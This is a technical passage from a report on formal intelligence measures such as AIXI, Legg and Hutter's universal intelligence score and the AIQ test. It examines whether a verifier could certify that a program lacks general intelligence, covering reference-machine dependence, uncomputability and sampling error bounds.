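Leike and Hutter's table also lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, based on a proof by Lattimore and Hutter. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0, a strongly optimal agent must stop making long runs of "down" after some step T. Another environment is identical until T, but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for "down" once the agent has chosen it enough times in a row. The agent never makes a long enough run, so it never discovers the higher reward.

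That proof covers only deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a randomised agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided its planning horizon does not keep growing. A randomised agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping, and Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is uncomputable, however, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, randomised or not, can have this property.

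Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. The toy agent with γ = 0.5 has the same problem, since in the generous environment it forever earns half of what it could. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds exploration and is weakly asymptotically optimal on every reference machine, provided the discounting is suitable. For γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), which makes an agent look further ahead the longer it runs, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.

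They also use the contrary environment to prove that no deterministic program has it under any discounting. They left open whether a program with access to random numbers could have it, though they thought this unlikely. The following argument, derived here, shows that it could not:

- Since the program is computable, so is the probability with which it picks each action after any given history.
- Let an environment estimate these probabilities to within 0.01, then pay 1 for the action that appears least likely and 0 for any other. This environment is computable.
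- With two or more actions to choose from, the program picks the paying action with probability at most 0.51 at every step, so its value never exceeds 0.51.
- A policy that follows the environment's rule earns 1 at every step. The program's shortfall is therefore always at least 0.49, and so is the average.

No program has even weak asymptotic optimality, so a verifier who certified that a system lacks it would again be certifying something true of all software. The property is more informative for smaller classes of environments. Lattimore and Hutter mention environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards, where their weakly optimal agent becomes computable if it has a source of random numbers.

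Even there, a certificate would give little reassurance, because a very capable system that stops learning late enough would get one. This is another argument derived here. Take a program that has the property in this class, and change it so that after a trillion steps it always takes action A. The class contains an environment that counts steps and rewards every action during the first trillion, but only action B afterwards. The changed program gets no reward there after the trillionth step, while the best policy gets the full reward. The program's average shortfall therefore tends to 1, and the verifier can correctly certify that it lacks the property. But the program behaves exactly like the original for the first trillion steps, which take more than 31,000 years at one action per second.

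An asymptotically optimal agent can also be useless. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that an agent caught in a trap may receive very little reward and still count as optimal, because the best policy would do just as badly from there. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives zero reward ever after. Some of this risk comes from the definition, since an agent has to explore a great deal to satisfy it. BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

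### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a computable agent called AIXItl. It competes with all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computing steps per action. Each of these programs must output an estimate of its own future reward along with every action. To keep out programs that overestimate themselves, AIXItl considers only those for which there is a proof, of at most P bits in a fixed logical system, that the estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward under AIXI's prior. It works like this:

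1. Before the first action, go through all strings of P bits and keep those that are valid proofs of this kind. Keep the programs they refer to, except those longer than l bits.
2. At each step, run every remaining program on the history for up to t computing steps. If a program has not finished by then, set its estimate to zero.
3. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to stage 2.

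The setup takes time proportional to P² × 2^P, and each action takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, about the size of a twelve-letter word in plain text, and t is one million steps, each action takes roughly 10^36 operations, ignoring constant factors. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 40 billion years per action.

AIXItl is at least as good as all its competitors in the sense that its estimate is at least as high as theirs after every history. An argument derived here gives a straightforward way to prove that a program lacks this property. The verifier presents a competitor that has a valid proof, and a history after which that competitor's estimate is higher than the program's. Anyone can then check the proof and run both programs.

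Such a certificate would show only that, on at least one occasion, a program within the limits has a higher provable estimate of its own reward than the certified program. It would not show that the certified program acts badly, or even worse than that competitor. A trained neural network usually produces no provable estimate of its future reward, so under these rules its estimate would count as zero. A competitor with a tiny positive estimate would then be enough to certify even the most capable network.

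Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their outputs. Some programs might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. Others might never overestimate their own performance, but with no proof of this, or only a very long one. If the claim in the title of *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) is right, AIXItl is also not the most powerful computable agent.

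### A gold standard for theory

Hutter proposed AIXI as a definition of the problem that artificial intelligence should solve, ignoring how much computation the solution would need. He calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and meant it to let researchers understand existing methods as approximations to one ideal. MC-AIXI-CTW, which was designed to approximate AIXI, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI despite their negative results, but only relative to a reference machine.

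An ideal can guide practical work only if programs can approach it, so Leike and Hutter require it to be limit computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has. Their 2015 paper shows that AIXI, contrary to Hutter's 2012 statement, does not meet this condition, partly because it has to recognise when two actions have exactly the same value. They find a limit-computable version that accepts slightly suboptimal actions and counts rewards from environments that come to an end. Guesses that improve with more computing time can help someone design an agent, but they are less useful to a verifier because the guess might still change after the certificate is signed.

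## How the choice of reference machine changes the verdict

AIXI and the universal intelligence score both depend on a reference machine, because the machine determines the length of the shortest program for each environment. Many universal machines could be used, and Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that the question of which one to choose had no answer in sight. The choice matters little in most of the theory of program length, because the invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between two machines. That limit is too loose to help with intelligence scores, so a verifier who may pick the machine can reach almost any verdict.

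### What the invariance theorem guarantees

By the invariance theorem, switching between two efficient reference machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant b. The proof in Bédard's lecture notes shows how large b can be. The reference machine U works from a numbered list of all machines. To imitate machine number i, a program for U begins with i, written so that U can tell where the number ends, followed by the program for machine i. The number takes up about 2 log₂ i + 1 bits, so imitating machine number 1,000 adds 19 bits, which is negligible in a program of a million bits. The same applies to programming languages such as LISP and Python.

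The choice of reference machine also has a limited effect on prediction. If a program uses weights based on K to predict a computable sequence one bit at a time, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine can raise this limit only by a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence's length.

In the universal intelligence score, however, K is in the exponent. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so 19 extra bits divide it by 2^19, or about 524,000. (Chollet's measure, which also uses program length, depends on the machine too.)

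A verifier could try to allow for this factor, but a short calculation, derived here, shows why that fails. If program lengths on U and V never differ by more than b bits, then no environment's weight differs by more than a factor of 2^b, and so

Υ_V(π) ≤ 2^b × Υ_U(π).

Suppose b is 19 and the verifier wants to conclude from tests on U that an agent scores below 0.5 on V. The agent would have to score below about one millionth on U. But if U has a program of 19 bits or fewer for an environment that always gives the maximum reward, this environment alone adds at least 1.9 millionths to every agent's score, so no agent could score low enough.

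### Machines made to order

The invariance theorem leaves room for extreme cases. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, a paper for a 2009 conference, proved that for any environment μ there is a reference machine on which an agent's score depends almost entirely on μ. His construction takes an ordinary machine and changes what its programs mean. One version looks like this:

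- The one-bit program "1" computes μ.
- A program that starts with between one and ten zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with eleven zeros runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would.

The new machine is universal, since it can still run every old program with eleven extra bits. But μ now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. An agent's score is therefore half its value in μ, plus less than 1/1,000.

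Let μ be chess. Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's account, but now it scores about 0.5, almost the maximum. With a threshold of 0.4, a verifier would refuse Deep Blue a certificate of non-generality but grant one to a brilliant mathematician who had never learned chess.

Leike and Hutter get a similar effect from a single action. They change the environments' weights directly and treat this as changing the reference machine. In their example, the rewards in one environment depend only on the agent's first action. Action α leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and action β leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. This environment gets 0.999 of the weight, and all environments share the other 0.001 in their ordinary proportions. Every deterministic policy then scores either above 0.999, if it starts with α, or below 0.001, if it starts with β, whatever it does afterwards.

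For any threshold between 0.001 and 0.999, the verdict then depends on one action. A versatile system that happens to begin with β is certified as lacking general intelligence, while a program that prints α forever is not.

The same trick works against AIXI. In Corollary 14, Leike and Hutter hold AIXI fixed and build an environment that sends an agent to hell if it takes AIXI's first action and to heaven if it takes any other. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, AIXI's score is arbitrarily close to 0, while other policies score close to 1. A verifier who used this machine would certify AIXI, the theory's model of perfect intelligence, as lacking general intelligence. Hibbard (2008) had already described a similar environment in the longer version of his paper. It contains a table of AIXI's possible behaviour during the first n steps, and at each of those steps it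 gives AIXI no reward and a rival agent full reward.

### Priors that AIXI never unlearns

The choice of reference machine can distort the agent as well as the test, since AIXI uses the same kind of weights as its prior beliefs. Experience corrects a bad prior in prediction, but Leike and Hutter use their dogmatic prior to show that it need not do so for AIXI.

Let π be any computable policy, for example "do nothing". Let ξ be the ordinary mixture, the weighted average of all environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior gives ν weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, where ε is small.

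1. As long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards. Nothing that happens can shift belief from one to the other, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
2. If AIXI departs from π, it earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The departure is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. If AIXI continues with π, it can expect whatever π would earn under ξ. When this is more than ε, AIXI continues with π.

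With ε = 0.001, AIXI keeps doing nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. In Leike and Hutter's prediction example, π gets every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward is immune to such a prior, because future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

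Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whether or not its guess was right, AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. The dogmatic prior stops it from taking the one action that would expose the false belief. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

According to Corollary 13, whatever machine the verifier uses for scoring, an AIXI built on some other machine gets arbitrarily close to the lowest score any policy can get. A verifier therefore can't assume that a system scores well just because it implements AIXI. According to Corollary 15, any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible score if the right machine is used for scoring.

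On a machine of the kind used in Corollary 15, the highest possible score may itself be low, so a verifier with a fixed threshold might still certify that the do-nothing program lacks general intelligence, along with every other program. A variant derived here avoids this problem by using an environment that gives the full reward for as long as the agent does what π does, and nothing from the first departure on. This environment is computable if π is. If the reference machine puts 99 per cent of the weight on it, π scores at least 0.99. If the machine puts that weight on the opposite environment instead, π scores at most 0.01. So for any deterministic program and any threshold between 0.01 and 0.99, one machine supports a certificate and another rules it out.

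The indifference prior removes all differences between agents. It applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions at each step, though the proof extends to more actions. Each program for its reference machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment.

A reference machine can give every policy the same score by reading extra program bits that change which actions are rewarded. For example, if an environment lasts one step and rewards pressing the left button, an extra bit of 0 leaves the reward on the left button and an extra bit of 1 moves it to the right. The two programs have the same length and therefore the same weight, so either button earns half the reward on average. Over m steps, the extra bits turn every sequence of actions into every other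 with equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. The verifier must then certify either all programs or none.

This construction weights an environment by all the programs that compute it, while Legg and Hutter's original formula counts only the shortest. Hibbard had remarked in 2008 that a sum over programs would allow a reference machine on which all agents score almost the same.

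### Attempts to exclude unnatural machines

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. The indifference machine, for instance, has no program of m bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime grows. The difficulty is to find a rule that excludes such machines and keeps the reasonable ones. (Pareto optimality needs no reference machine, but every policy has it.)

One candidate is to require short translators. A machine would qualify only if it and some agreed machine U could each run the other's programs with few extra bits. The table shows how many extra bits are needed for the machines above. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their two machines, and the figures for Hibbard's follow from his construction.

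| Machine | Extra bits to run U's programs on it | What U needs in order to imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | Descriptions of U and m |
| Dogmatic, policy π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | Descriptions of U, π and ε |
| Hibbard's, environment μ | 11 | A description of μ and a few fixed rules |

The rule excludes the indifference machine for long-lived agents, since a lifetime of a million steps needs a translator of a million bits. It does little to exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the translator's length is 10 bits, or 11 with the weight ε/2 used in the proof, which is little more than one character of ordinary text. If the policy is "do nothing", its description is short, so the translator in the other direction can be short too. Any limit high enough to allow both LISP and Python would presumably allow this machine.

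Corollary 15 can require a much smaller ε, because AIXI abandons π once π's expected reward falls below ε. But each halving of ε adds only one bit. The rule also needs an agreed machine U to start from, and Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to U.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid having to agree on a reference machine. He starts with a string s of a million random bits. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no short program for s, so random input would produce it with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints s when its input is "0", and after a "1" it behaves like the ordinary one. Random input to this computer produces s at least half the time. The second computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs all of s to imitate the second. Müller's idea was that unnatural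 computers are generally hard for other computers to imitate, and that this could define them.

To make it precise, he imagined a random walk among universal computers. The walk can start at any universal computer, which reads a random bit. After reading that bit, the computer can behave like a different computer, and if that one is also universal, the walk moves to it. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that one. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would form a stationary distribution and would measure how natural each computer is without reference to any particular machine.

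Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an endless series of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, .... At Mᵢ the walk reads i random bits. If all of them are 0, it goes back to an ordinary computer, and otherwise it moves on to the next in the series. The chance of going back shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ never goes back with probability about 0.29. Some restricted sets of computers do have a stationary distribution, but then somebody has to choose the set. Müller also argues that every such attempt will leave some arbitrariness, because renaming the objects that the strings describe always gives an equally good set of computers.

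Weighting environments equally, rather than by program length, makes the measure subject to the No Free Lunch theorem. Hibbard proved a version for environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never return to the same one. With equal weights, every agent's score across these environments is the average of the possible rewards. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 in some situation, another gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent meets the situation at most once, so it cannot use what it has learned to tell which of the two it is in. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps predict the future. He proposes defining environments in an ordinary programming language without recursion and with limits on program length. The language would include numerical operations, since people describe the physical world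 largely in numbers.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the idea of intelligent software is itself the problem. What a program does depends on whatever interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. He compares treating software as intelligent in itself to Descartes' separation of mind and body. He proposes choosing policies by "weakness" instead of simplicity. Among the policies that fit the examples seen so far, the weakest is the one compatible with the most possible outcomes. Weakness depends on what a policy permits, not how it is written, so it stays the same when the programming language changes.

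To count outcomes, though, Bennett needs a finite vocabulary of statements about the world, which he calls an abstraction layer. One example is everything that can be true or false of a particular computer. His result that weakness is the best guide holds within a fixed layer and assumes that all tasks are equally likely. A verifier who used his proposal would not have to choose a reference machine, but would still have to choose the layer and defend that assumption.

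### A machine chosen by convention

A defender of universal intelligence can reply that the choice of reference machine doesn't matter much in practice, because nobody would propose Hibbard's chess machine in good faith. A committee could choose a reference machine by convention, as scientists do with units of measurement.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* shows what such a convention might look like. It uses BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and adds a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. Each environment program has 1,000 computing steps to respond to each action and is discarded if it takes longer. Rewards range from −100 to +100, and one bit in each program determines whether their sign is reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. The procedure also deletes pointless code and discards programs that never read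 input or never write output. The paper predicts that, for typical learning algorithms and a fairly natural machine, the choice of machine would matter, but perhaps not so much as to make a useful test impossible.

This makes the defence plausible for comparing agents, but a certificate depends on whether a score falls below a threshold, and that can also change from one sensible machine to another. According to the paper, a machine resembling LISP gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, gives more weight to environments with a logical structure. A program that is good with lists and bad with rules could score above the threshold on the LISP-like machine and below it on the Prolog-like one. The paper also considers a machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary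 physics. That would suit a verifier who worries about real-world abilities, but it would be much harder to build, and the verifier would have to defend the choice of each detail.

A certificate that relied on a convention would therefore have to declare, at a minimum:

- the reference machine, including its full instruction set and any rules for discarding programs;
- how it encodes actions, observations and rewards;
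- the time limit for the environment and the length of each trial;
- the threshold and the scale it belongs to, since 0.5 means one thing when scores run from 0 to 1 and another when they run from −100 to +100;
- whether the system could practise on sample environments beforehand;
- when the verifier settled all this, which must be before examining the program.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* claims that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they can train on samples first. In the heaven and hell example, an agent that explored a few samples would discover that α is rewarded and would then score above 0.999. Training therefore keeps capable learners from being wrongly certified as lacking general intelligence, provided they explore, which AIXI with a dogmatic prior would not do. The harmless program that always prints α also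 scores above 0.999, so even with training the verifier would have to refuse it a certificate.

The verifier could also name several reference machines in advance and issue a certificate only if the program scored below the threshold on all of them. This would require more testing, but it would rule out certificates that depend on the quirks of one machine. A developer who knew the list could still train a capable system to do badly in the simple environments that receive the most weight under those machines.

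## Why a low universal intelligence score cannot be computed

Choosing a reference machine in advance gives every program a definite universal intelligence score, but doesn't provide a way to find it. The score is a sum over infinitely many environments, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. This alone doesn't rule out certifying a low score, since a verifier needs only a proof that the score is below the threshold. But an upper bound is much harder to get than a lower one.

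### Complexity is easy to bound from above only

The short proof that no program computes K imagines a program that prints a string too complex for it to print. Gregory Chaitin turned the same idea into a theorem about proofs, which matters more to a verifier. In Bédard's lecture notes the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and a number k. Write a program that goes through all the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some string y has complexity greater than k, and then prints y.
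2. This program contains the theory's axioms and rules, the number k and a few fixed instructions. Writing down k takes about 2 log k bits, so for large k the whole program is shorter than k bits.
3. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than k bits would print y, and the theory would have proved something false.
4. A theory that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof, for any string y.

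Only finitely many strings have a program of k bits or fewer, so the unprovable statement is true of nearly all strings. Bédard supposes that the complexity of set theory is 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but set theory could not then prove this for any of them.

An upper bound on a string's complexity is easier to find, because the length of any program that prints the string is one. A computer can run all programs side by side, adding longer programs and running more steps each round, and record the shortest program found so far for each string. The length of that program eventually reaches the string's complexity, K, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

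The computer approaches the weights from below instead, because an environment's weight rises each time a shorter program for it turns up. For a single environment the uncertainty hardly matters, because 2^(−5,000) is negligible. But the weights of infinitely many environments might still rise, and the verifier has to allow for all of them at once.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter measured the difficulty of computing AIXI with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a program would need to solve them. At level Δ₁, a program halts with the right answer. At Δ₂, the level of limit computability, its answers eventually settle on the right one. At Δ₃, they settle on the right one only if the program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. At Δ₄, the program needs a stronger oracle, which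 also determines whether programs that use the first oracle halt.

The table gives levels that are high enough for each agent. "Nearly optimal" means within a fixed distance ε of the best possible value after every history.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Nearly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
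| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

Accepting an agent within ε of optimal lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to recognise exact ties between actions. Leike and Hutter add that ε may shrink towards zero over time, so the agent falls only slightly short of optimal in the long run.

The two discounted versions differ in how they treat environments that may stop responding. AIXI has to consider such environments because no algorithm can pick out the programs that never stop (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). The original definition counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a tiny reward and leads to an endless future without rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised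 definition counts every reward when it arrives, which corrects this choice and lowers the level by one.

The first row shows that the difficulty comes from summing over environments. If the environment is known and never ends, a program can compute a nearly optimal policy, because it can ignore all rewards beyond the point where discounting makes them negligible. Testing a given program can ignore late rewards too, because the program's late behaviour barely affects its value. Rice's theorem, which limits what anyone can predict about programs in general, is therefore not the main obstacle.

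### A lower bound that can rise forever

The next two arguments are derived here. They use the version of the score in Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors, which discounts rewards and sums over all lower semicomputable environments. These are environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, including those that may stop. A program can list them all, possibly with repetitions, and each entry gets the weight 2^(−K) for the complexity of its number on the list. Suppose also that the discount factors γₘ are computable and add up to 1. The score of a computable policy π is then

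Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) × Σ(m) Σ(h) γₘ × rₘ × ν(h).

Here ν runs over the entries on the list, and w(ν) is the weight of ν. The sum over h covers all m-step histories in which the actions are the ones π would take. The reward at the last step of h is rₘ, and ν(h) is the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards in h.

1. Since π is computable, a program can list these histories.
2. It can approach each ν(h) from below, by the definition of the class.
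3. It can approach each weight from below by finding shorter programs.
4. The rewards and discount factors are never negative, so better estimates and additional terms can only increase the sum.
5. The running total therefore rises towards Υ(π).

This agrees with the published results. Leike and Hutter use the non-negative rewards in the same way for the value of the best policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove a general theorem that covers this case when there are finitely many possible rewards and one of them is zero.

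As with any lower semicomputable number, the running total can confirm that the score exceeds a threshold, but never that it falls short of it. For that, a verifier would need a second program, one that produces falling upper estimates which converge to the score. No such program exists, because it would make K computable:

1. With both programs running, the verifier could make the gap between the lower and upper estimates as small as desired.
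2. The list contains infinitely many entries that give full reward at every step. You can write them by adding a different comment to the same program each time. Every policy has a value of 1 in them, so the entry with number n contributes exactly 2^(−K(n)) to the score.
3. Suppose the shortest program found so far for n has k bits. The lower estimate then includes at most 2^(−k) for this entry. If a shorter program existed, the entry would really contribute at least twice as much, and the score would exceed the lower estimate by at least 2^(−k).
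4. Once the gap is smaller than 2^(−k), there can be no shorter program, so K(n) = k.
5. The verifier could compute K in this way for infinitely many numbers n, and could then write a short program that finds and prints one too complex for it to print. This is the original contradiction.

The same limit applies to proofs. A computer can list every theorem of the form "Υ(π) is less than q", so if these bounds came arbitrarily close to the score, the list would serve as the second program. In any theory that proves only true statements, the provable upper bounds therefore stay some distance above the score. A certificate may exist for a program that scores far below the threshold, but not for every program that scores below it.

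The asymmetry depends on scoring with rewards. Wyeth and Hutter point out that turning non-negative rewards into penalties reverses it, so a program can approach the value from above. A verifier could then define general intelligence as keeping the total penalty within a set limit, and wait for the system to exceed that limit. Each failure would add permanently to the total, and the wait would end for every system that lacked general intelligence.

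Scoring agents by penalties changes what the score measures. An environment that stops imposes no further penalties, so an agent can do well by ending its environments. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of agents whose rewards are all negative. To convert a limit on penalties into a threshold on the original score, the verifier would need to know the total weight of all environments, which is also uncomputable.

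### The gap in the crude upper bound

Legg and Hutter's original sum contains only computable environments, which never stop responding. For this version, the verifier can try the crude upper bound S + (1 − W), where W is the total weight of the tested environments and S is their contribution to the score. The calculation of how well this bound works is again this report's own.

Let us be generous and suppose that someone supplies an endless list of programs that all respond at every step. (No program could produce a complete list of them.) Suppose also that rewards are discounted, so the verifier can calculate the system's value in each environment as precisely as necessary. As the verifier tests more environments and finds shorter programs for them, S rises towards Υ(π) and W rises towards the total weight T. The upper bound falls towards

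Υ(π) + (1 − T).

T is less than 1 because some programs never halt and others duplicate what a shorter program does. So the bound stays at least 1 − T above the score, however long the verifier works.

To close the gap, the verifier would have to replace the 1 in the formula with upper bounds that converge to T. But T is the score of an imaginary agent that earns full reward in every environment on the list, so the argument about the always-paying environments applies to every entry and shows that no program can produce such bounds.

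Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the system's true score is 0.2. If T is 0.8, the upper bound falls towards 0.4, and the verifier will eventually be able to issue a certificate. If T is 0.6, the bound never goes below 0.6, so the verifier can never issue one. Since T is unknown, the verifier can't tell whether more testing will lead to a certificate.

Without the supplied list, the verifier also has to decide which programs count as environments. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and give full reward at every step after finding one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, this program never responds and contributes nothing. Until someone proves it, the verifier has to keep the program's weight in the upper bound.

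A single undecided program contributes little to the gap. Bédard estimates that knowing the first few thousand bits of the halting probability, the chance that a randomly chosen program halts, would be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture, so that program's weight is minute. The gap comes from all undecided programs together, and the shorter ones contribute most.

The choice of reference machine can also make the gap small. If the machine puts 0.999 of the weight on the heaven and hell environment, the untested part of the score is at most 0.001 once the verifier has observed the system's first action. A certificate is then easy to get, but only because the score measures almost nothing about general intelligence.

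### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Shane Legg and Joel Veness made the score computable by changing it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) they define the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of environments. With BF as the reference machine, it works like this:

1. Draw random symbols until the symbol that ends a program appears. Each extra bit halves the probability of drawing a particular program, so the sampling takes care of the weights and nobody has to calculate K.
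2. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of steps. The program can read the agent's earlier actions. Discard it if it exceeds the time limit for a response.
3. Repeat this with many programs and average the results.

About 90 per cent of programs stay within the time limit. The weights are not exactly those of the original formula, because an environment can be selected through any of the programs that produce it. But the method needs far less computation than an earlier test, the C-test, which took more than two trillion program runs to establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

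In their main tests, Legg and Veness fix the length of each trial instead of discounting rewards, because discounting would give the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned the most. Anything an agent would learn after the trial ends therefore does not count.

They tested six kinds of agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq keeps track of the average reward for each action but ignores observations.
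- Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by building a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing power. Random scored zero, as designed. In trials of 100,000 steps, the other agents ranked in the order listed, with MC-AIXI scoring highest. Legg and Veness expected this order, so the result is some evidence that the test measures what they wanted it to.

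When the trials were shorter, all the learning agents scored lower. Their ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose complex model seems to learn slowly. Legg and Veness tried and failed to modify MC-AIXI to do as well in shorter trials. A verifier who used short trials could therefore certify that a slow learner lacks general intelligence even though it would rank first in longer ones.

MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently when it ran more simulations before each action. A certificate that a program scores low with one amount of computing power would not apply to the same program with more.

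The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the reference machine by using 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of 5 and by swapping the order of observation and reward. Raising the time limit had no measurable effect. But all these machines are variants of BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have provided only one data point. A stable ranking is also not enough to certify that a system lacks general intelligence, since all the scores could move across a threshold without changing their order.

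Legg and Veness also looked at which environments the test contains. In a sample of 200,000 programs, nearly 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, but by about 30 symbols many environments seemed incomprehensible to them. The test therefore includes more than trivial games, although its harder environments are arbitrary programs rather than tasks that people need done.

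### What the error bars cover

Sampling gives the verifier the upper bound that the infinite sum could not. Suppose every trial has a result between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent trials differs from the true average by ε or more with probability at most

2 × e^(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least

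ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4.

That means 18,445 sampled programs. A certificate needs only the upper bound, which takes 14,979. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. AIQ rewards run from −100 to +100, so an error of 0.01 is 2 points on that scale. With 10,000 independent trials, the error would be about 2.7 points.

Legg and Veness used several methods to get more precision from the same number of trials. They divided programs into groups by features such as length and sampled more from the groups whose results varied most, which made the test about four times as efficient. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that lucky and unlucky results partly cancelled out. With these methods, the trials are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the simple calculation does not apply directly, and they give approximate 95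 per cent intervals instead.

These error bars apply only to BF programs that respond within the time limit, in trials of the chosen length. The verifier can remove the time limit, at a price, by an argument derived here. Instead of discarding programs that take too long, count each of them as a complete success. This can only overestimate the system's score. If 10 per cent of programs exceed the limit and the system averages 0.3 on the rest, the upper estimate is

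0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37,

plus 0.01 for sampling error. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier can issue a certificate that holds with 95 per cent confidence even for programs that may take arbitrarily long to respond. A higher time limit would reduce the 10 per cent, but never below the share of programs that don't respond at all. This is the same gap as in the crude upper bound, except that here the verifier can measure how much it costs.

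The verifier still has to choose a threshold, and results from a related test suggest this could be difficult. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a simple Q-learning program in small environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the program, and suspect that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. The result fits Legg and Hutter's doubt about whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. If people would not, no threshold would separate the two.

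## Skill-acquisition efficiency

The universal intelligence score measures the reward an agent collects, regardless of what the agent knew beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill without making it any better at learning. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skill. A verifier could then try to certify that a system's efficiency is low.

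Developers can give a system skill by building in their own knowledge, as when an engineer writes a chatbot's answer to every expected question, or by supplying training data. Chollet's example of the second method is a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. Such a table can master any video game, because a computer can generate as many situations as it needs. But its ability to generalise depends only on how it measures similarity, and more data doesn't improve that.

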